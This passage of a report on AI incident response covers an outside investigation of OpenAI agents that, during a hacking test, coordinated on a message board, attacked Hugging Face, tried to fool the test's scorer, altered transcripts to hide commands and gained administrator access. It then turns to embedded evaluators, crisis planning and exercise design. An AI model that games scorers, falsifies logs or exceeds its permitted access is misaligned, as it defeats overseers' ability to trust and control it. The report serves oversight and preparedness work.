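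The agreement covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added one about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. It also set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

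The investigators' access improved as the work went on. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

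The investigators then checked how complete the records were. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the records covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. Future investigators could use the same check to test completeness without relying on the company's word that it has handed over everything.

#### What the investigation added

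The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also changed the explanation of the motive. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and much less to steal the answers.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which the test's creators estimate was true of 30–40% of the target programs. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove success. They expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

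This suggests a cheap precaution that a timeline of stolen passwords would not: find and remove the impossible tasks before running the test.

The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The investigators found only small, obvious examples but couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI also didn't copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it.

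#### How far to trust it

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside analysis was 91 pages long and was published the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before then and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public version except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and stated that, apart from the removals they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

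The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators who need the next company's permission will always feel this pressure, much more than an official body with a legal right of access would.

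The investigators also had so much data that they relied on AI agents to read most of it, and those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misrepresented some of the evidence. A second team using a different model could have checked a sample, but the full transcripts remain sealed. Simon had to work from published accounts and treats them as partial evidence that could be biased in either direction.

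### Standing access for outside assessors

An assessor who already works inside a company can start investigating on the day of an incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is convincing because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. But access alone isn't enough, since OpenAI's staff saw the warnings in May and June and didn't stop the test.

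Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

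Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how a redaction differs from a veto. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. After an incident, a government agency could receive the full version in confidence and check the reasoning for them.

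OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the projects give an idea of the scale:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement.
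- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee level" access, but OpenAI's new safety programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

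Neither Apollo's work nor Transluce's would cover why on-call staff let a dangerous test continue. Companies could add a clause to their agreements with assessors that lets those already on site switch to investigating an incident at once, with access to the security logs and the staff involved. They would also need a way to get the victim's evidence, which no agreement between a developer and its assessor can supply.

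### From findings to plans

A finding starts to become a plan when it identifies something a particular person must be able to do. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, for example, the company lacked a second way to stop a run. A plan would assign that capability to a team, set a time limit and schedule a test with the automatic system switched off.

Investigations can only produce plans for things that have already gone wrong. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for governments to prepare for other crises without guessing which is most likely. It cites Britain's experience with pandemics as a warning. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread COVID-19.

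The method has three steps:

1. **Collect varied scenarios.** The team used four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. In each class, they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few actors had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval.
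2. **Rate each capability against each scenario.** A capability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment". Raters decide whether it would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
3. **Choose a rule for setting priorities.** A cautious government might want capabilities that help in many scenarios and seldom do harm. Another might count only those that could stop a crisis.

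If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud machines, a government would need to detect the copy, know which agency was in charge, reach the cloud provider and have the legal power to order a shutdown. A government that can do the first three but lacks the legal power needs a new law rather than more monitoring.

#### What the pilot found

The pilot's most important result for joint responses is that two coordination capabilities (mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries) ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should fix coordination first. They recommend two cheap steps, which are naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking existing relationships with AI companies, suppliers and allies.

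Mobilising institutions ranked highly, but when the team counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, it qualified in 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployed system qualified in 32%, the highest share under that rule. This makes sense, because coordination can't stop an agent unless one of the participants can shut it down. The high ranking may partly reflect the wording, since "mobilise institutions" applies to more situations than a specific technical action.

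The team judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 rated capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of working (an invented figure), all 12 would work about 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

These results are tentative, and the ranking produced so far is less convincing than the method. The team had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a large panel of experts. It also preferred the more severe scenario when several fitted the same combination. The ratings assume a generally competent government, so a real government would still have to check its own staff and laws.

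### Designing an exercise that can fail

In a tabletop exercise, responders talk through a simulated incident. These exercises are cheap, but participants can easily end up only describing what they would do, without discovering problems such as a wrong phone number. A useful exercise includes tasks that participants could fail.

An exercise should hide some information from each team. In one based on the Hugging Face break-in, the victim's team might get a server name it doesn't recognise, while the developer's team gets an alert about its own network. Only the organisers know that the two are connected. The teams succeed if they compare their evidence without being prompted.

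An hour before an exercise starts, the organisers draw lots and send some participants home. If these include the incident lead or the only engineer who understands the logs, their deputies have to take over without calling them. At least one exercise should take place at a weekend.

**The exercise should run in real time.** The simulated agent follows a timetable and doesn't wait for the discussion to finish. Organisers could copy the pace of 19 July, when OpenAI's agents began reading stored secrets less than three hours after the first alert. If a team wants to warn another company, it has to reach a real person there by phone.

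The organisers set pass marks beforehand. They could use the response intervals from the Hugging Face case, count how many of ten planted passwords the teams cancelled, and check whether anyone destroyed evidence. Some exercises should be false alarms, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by shutting everything down each time.

Organisers need a drill on real equipment, not just a discussion, to test whether a shutdown command works. For example, they could try the command on a harmless agent in an isolated network. They should also keep the results out of staff appraisals so that people are willing to report mistakes, which is why aviation protects those who do.

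### What earlier exercises measured

CISA's two exercises tested information sharing during AI security incidents. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second tested a draft of the agency's playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Testing a draft on the people who will use it is good practice, but the agency's summary lists the exercises' aims and no response times, scores or failures, so outsiders can't tell whether the draft helped. CISA has published the scenarios, which other organisers can reuse with their own pass marks.

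At the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the law held in London in December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries took part in a session on serious AI incidents. The session was a discussion, not an empirical study. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, AI lacks the mandatory, routine exercises that aviation and nuclear safety have. One recommendation was to require developers to show that they can respond to an incident before they release a high-risk system. The recommendations had notable support but were not a consensus.

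*The Race to Save Lives* (Simon, Adini and colleagues, 2014) describes an Israeli–Jordanian earthquake drill whose results were measured. Two mixed teams of eight people searched a university campus for 22 volunteers playing casualties. Both teams had radios and phones, and one also used a shared Facebook group and Twitter.

| Result | With social media | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties found | 21 of 22 (95.45%) | 19 of 22 (86.36%) |
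| Average time to reach those found | 27.2 minutes | 40.0 minutes |
| First casualty reached | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Last casualty reached | 55 minutes | 62 minutes |

The drill provides very little evidence about shared channels, although it had many of the features of a good exercise. The casualties were hidden, the teams were timed, and either team could miss someone.

One team missed one casualty and the other missed three, a difference that could easily be chance. If each miss had been equally likely to fall to either team, a split at least that uneven would happen about 61% of the time. The difference in speed looks stronger, and Simon and colleagues found it statistically significant. But their test treated each casualty as independent evidence, although a team's decisions affected how quickly it reached all of them. In effect, the drill compared only two teams, and the faster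 one may simply have searched in a better order.

The teams also had different information. Casualties could post photographs and rough descriptions of their location on the social media channels, and the organisers posted further hints there. The drill therefore can't separate the benefit of coordinating through a shared channel from the benefit of receiving clues. Some of the researchers also helped write the procedure that the drill tested (Simon, Aharonson-Daniel and colleagues, 2015, *Cross-border emergency coordination and communications using social media*).

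Passing a single exercise is weak evidence that a team is ready. A team that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing one exercise, but only about a 3% chance of passing five different exercises in a row. Running several short exercises a year is therefore better than running one large one.

### What to have ready

The pass marks below are starting points. Organisers should tighten them once teams meet them regularly.

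| Have ready | How to test it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A contact and a deputy at each organisation | Call without warning on a Sunday night | Someone who can act answers within 15 minutes |
| A rule for raising a joint alert | Give duty staff an odd but inconclusive log | They call the outside contact without waiting for a manager |
| A lead for every task | Remove the lead halfway through an exercise | A deputy takes over within 10 minutes, and every task still has an owner |
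| A template for the first notice | Send a completed one to a partner's duty officer | The officer can name the account to cancel and the server to preserve |
| A shared channel | Give two companies matching clues | They find the match within an hour |
| A shutdown method with a manual backup | Disable the automatic version during a harmless test run | Staff stop the run within 30 minutes, and someone outside the team confirms it |
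| Logs that agents can't alter | Have a tester change a copy of the logs | Investigators find the change and recover the original |
| A signed agreement with an investigator | Request the records from the last exercise | The investigator can start work within a day |
| A public list of recommendations | Pick one marked as complete and repeat the original failure | The fix holds |
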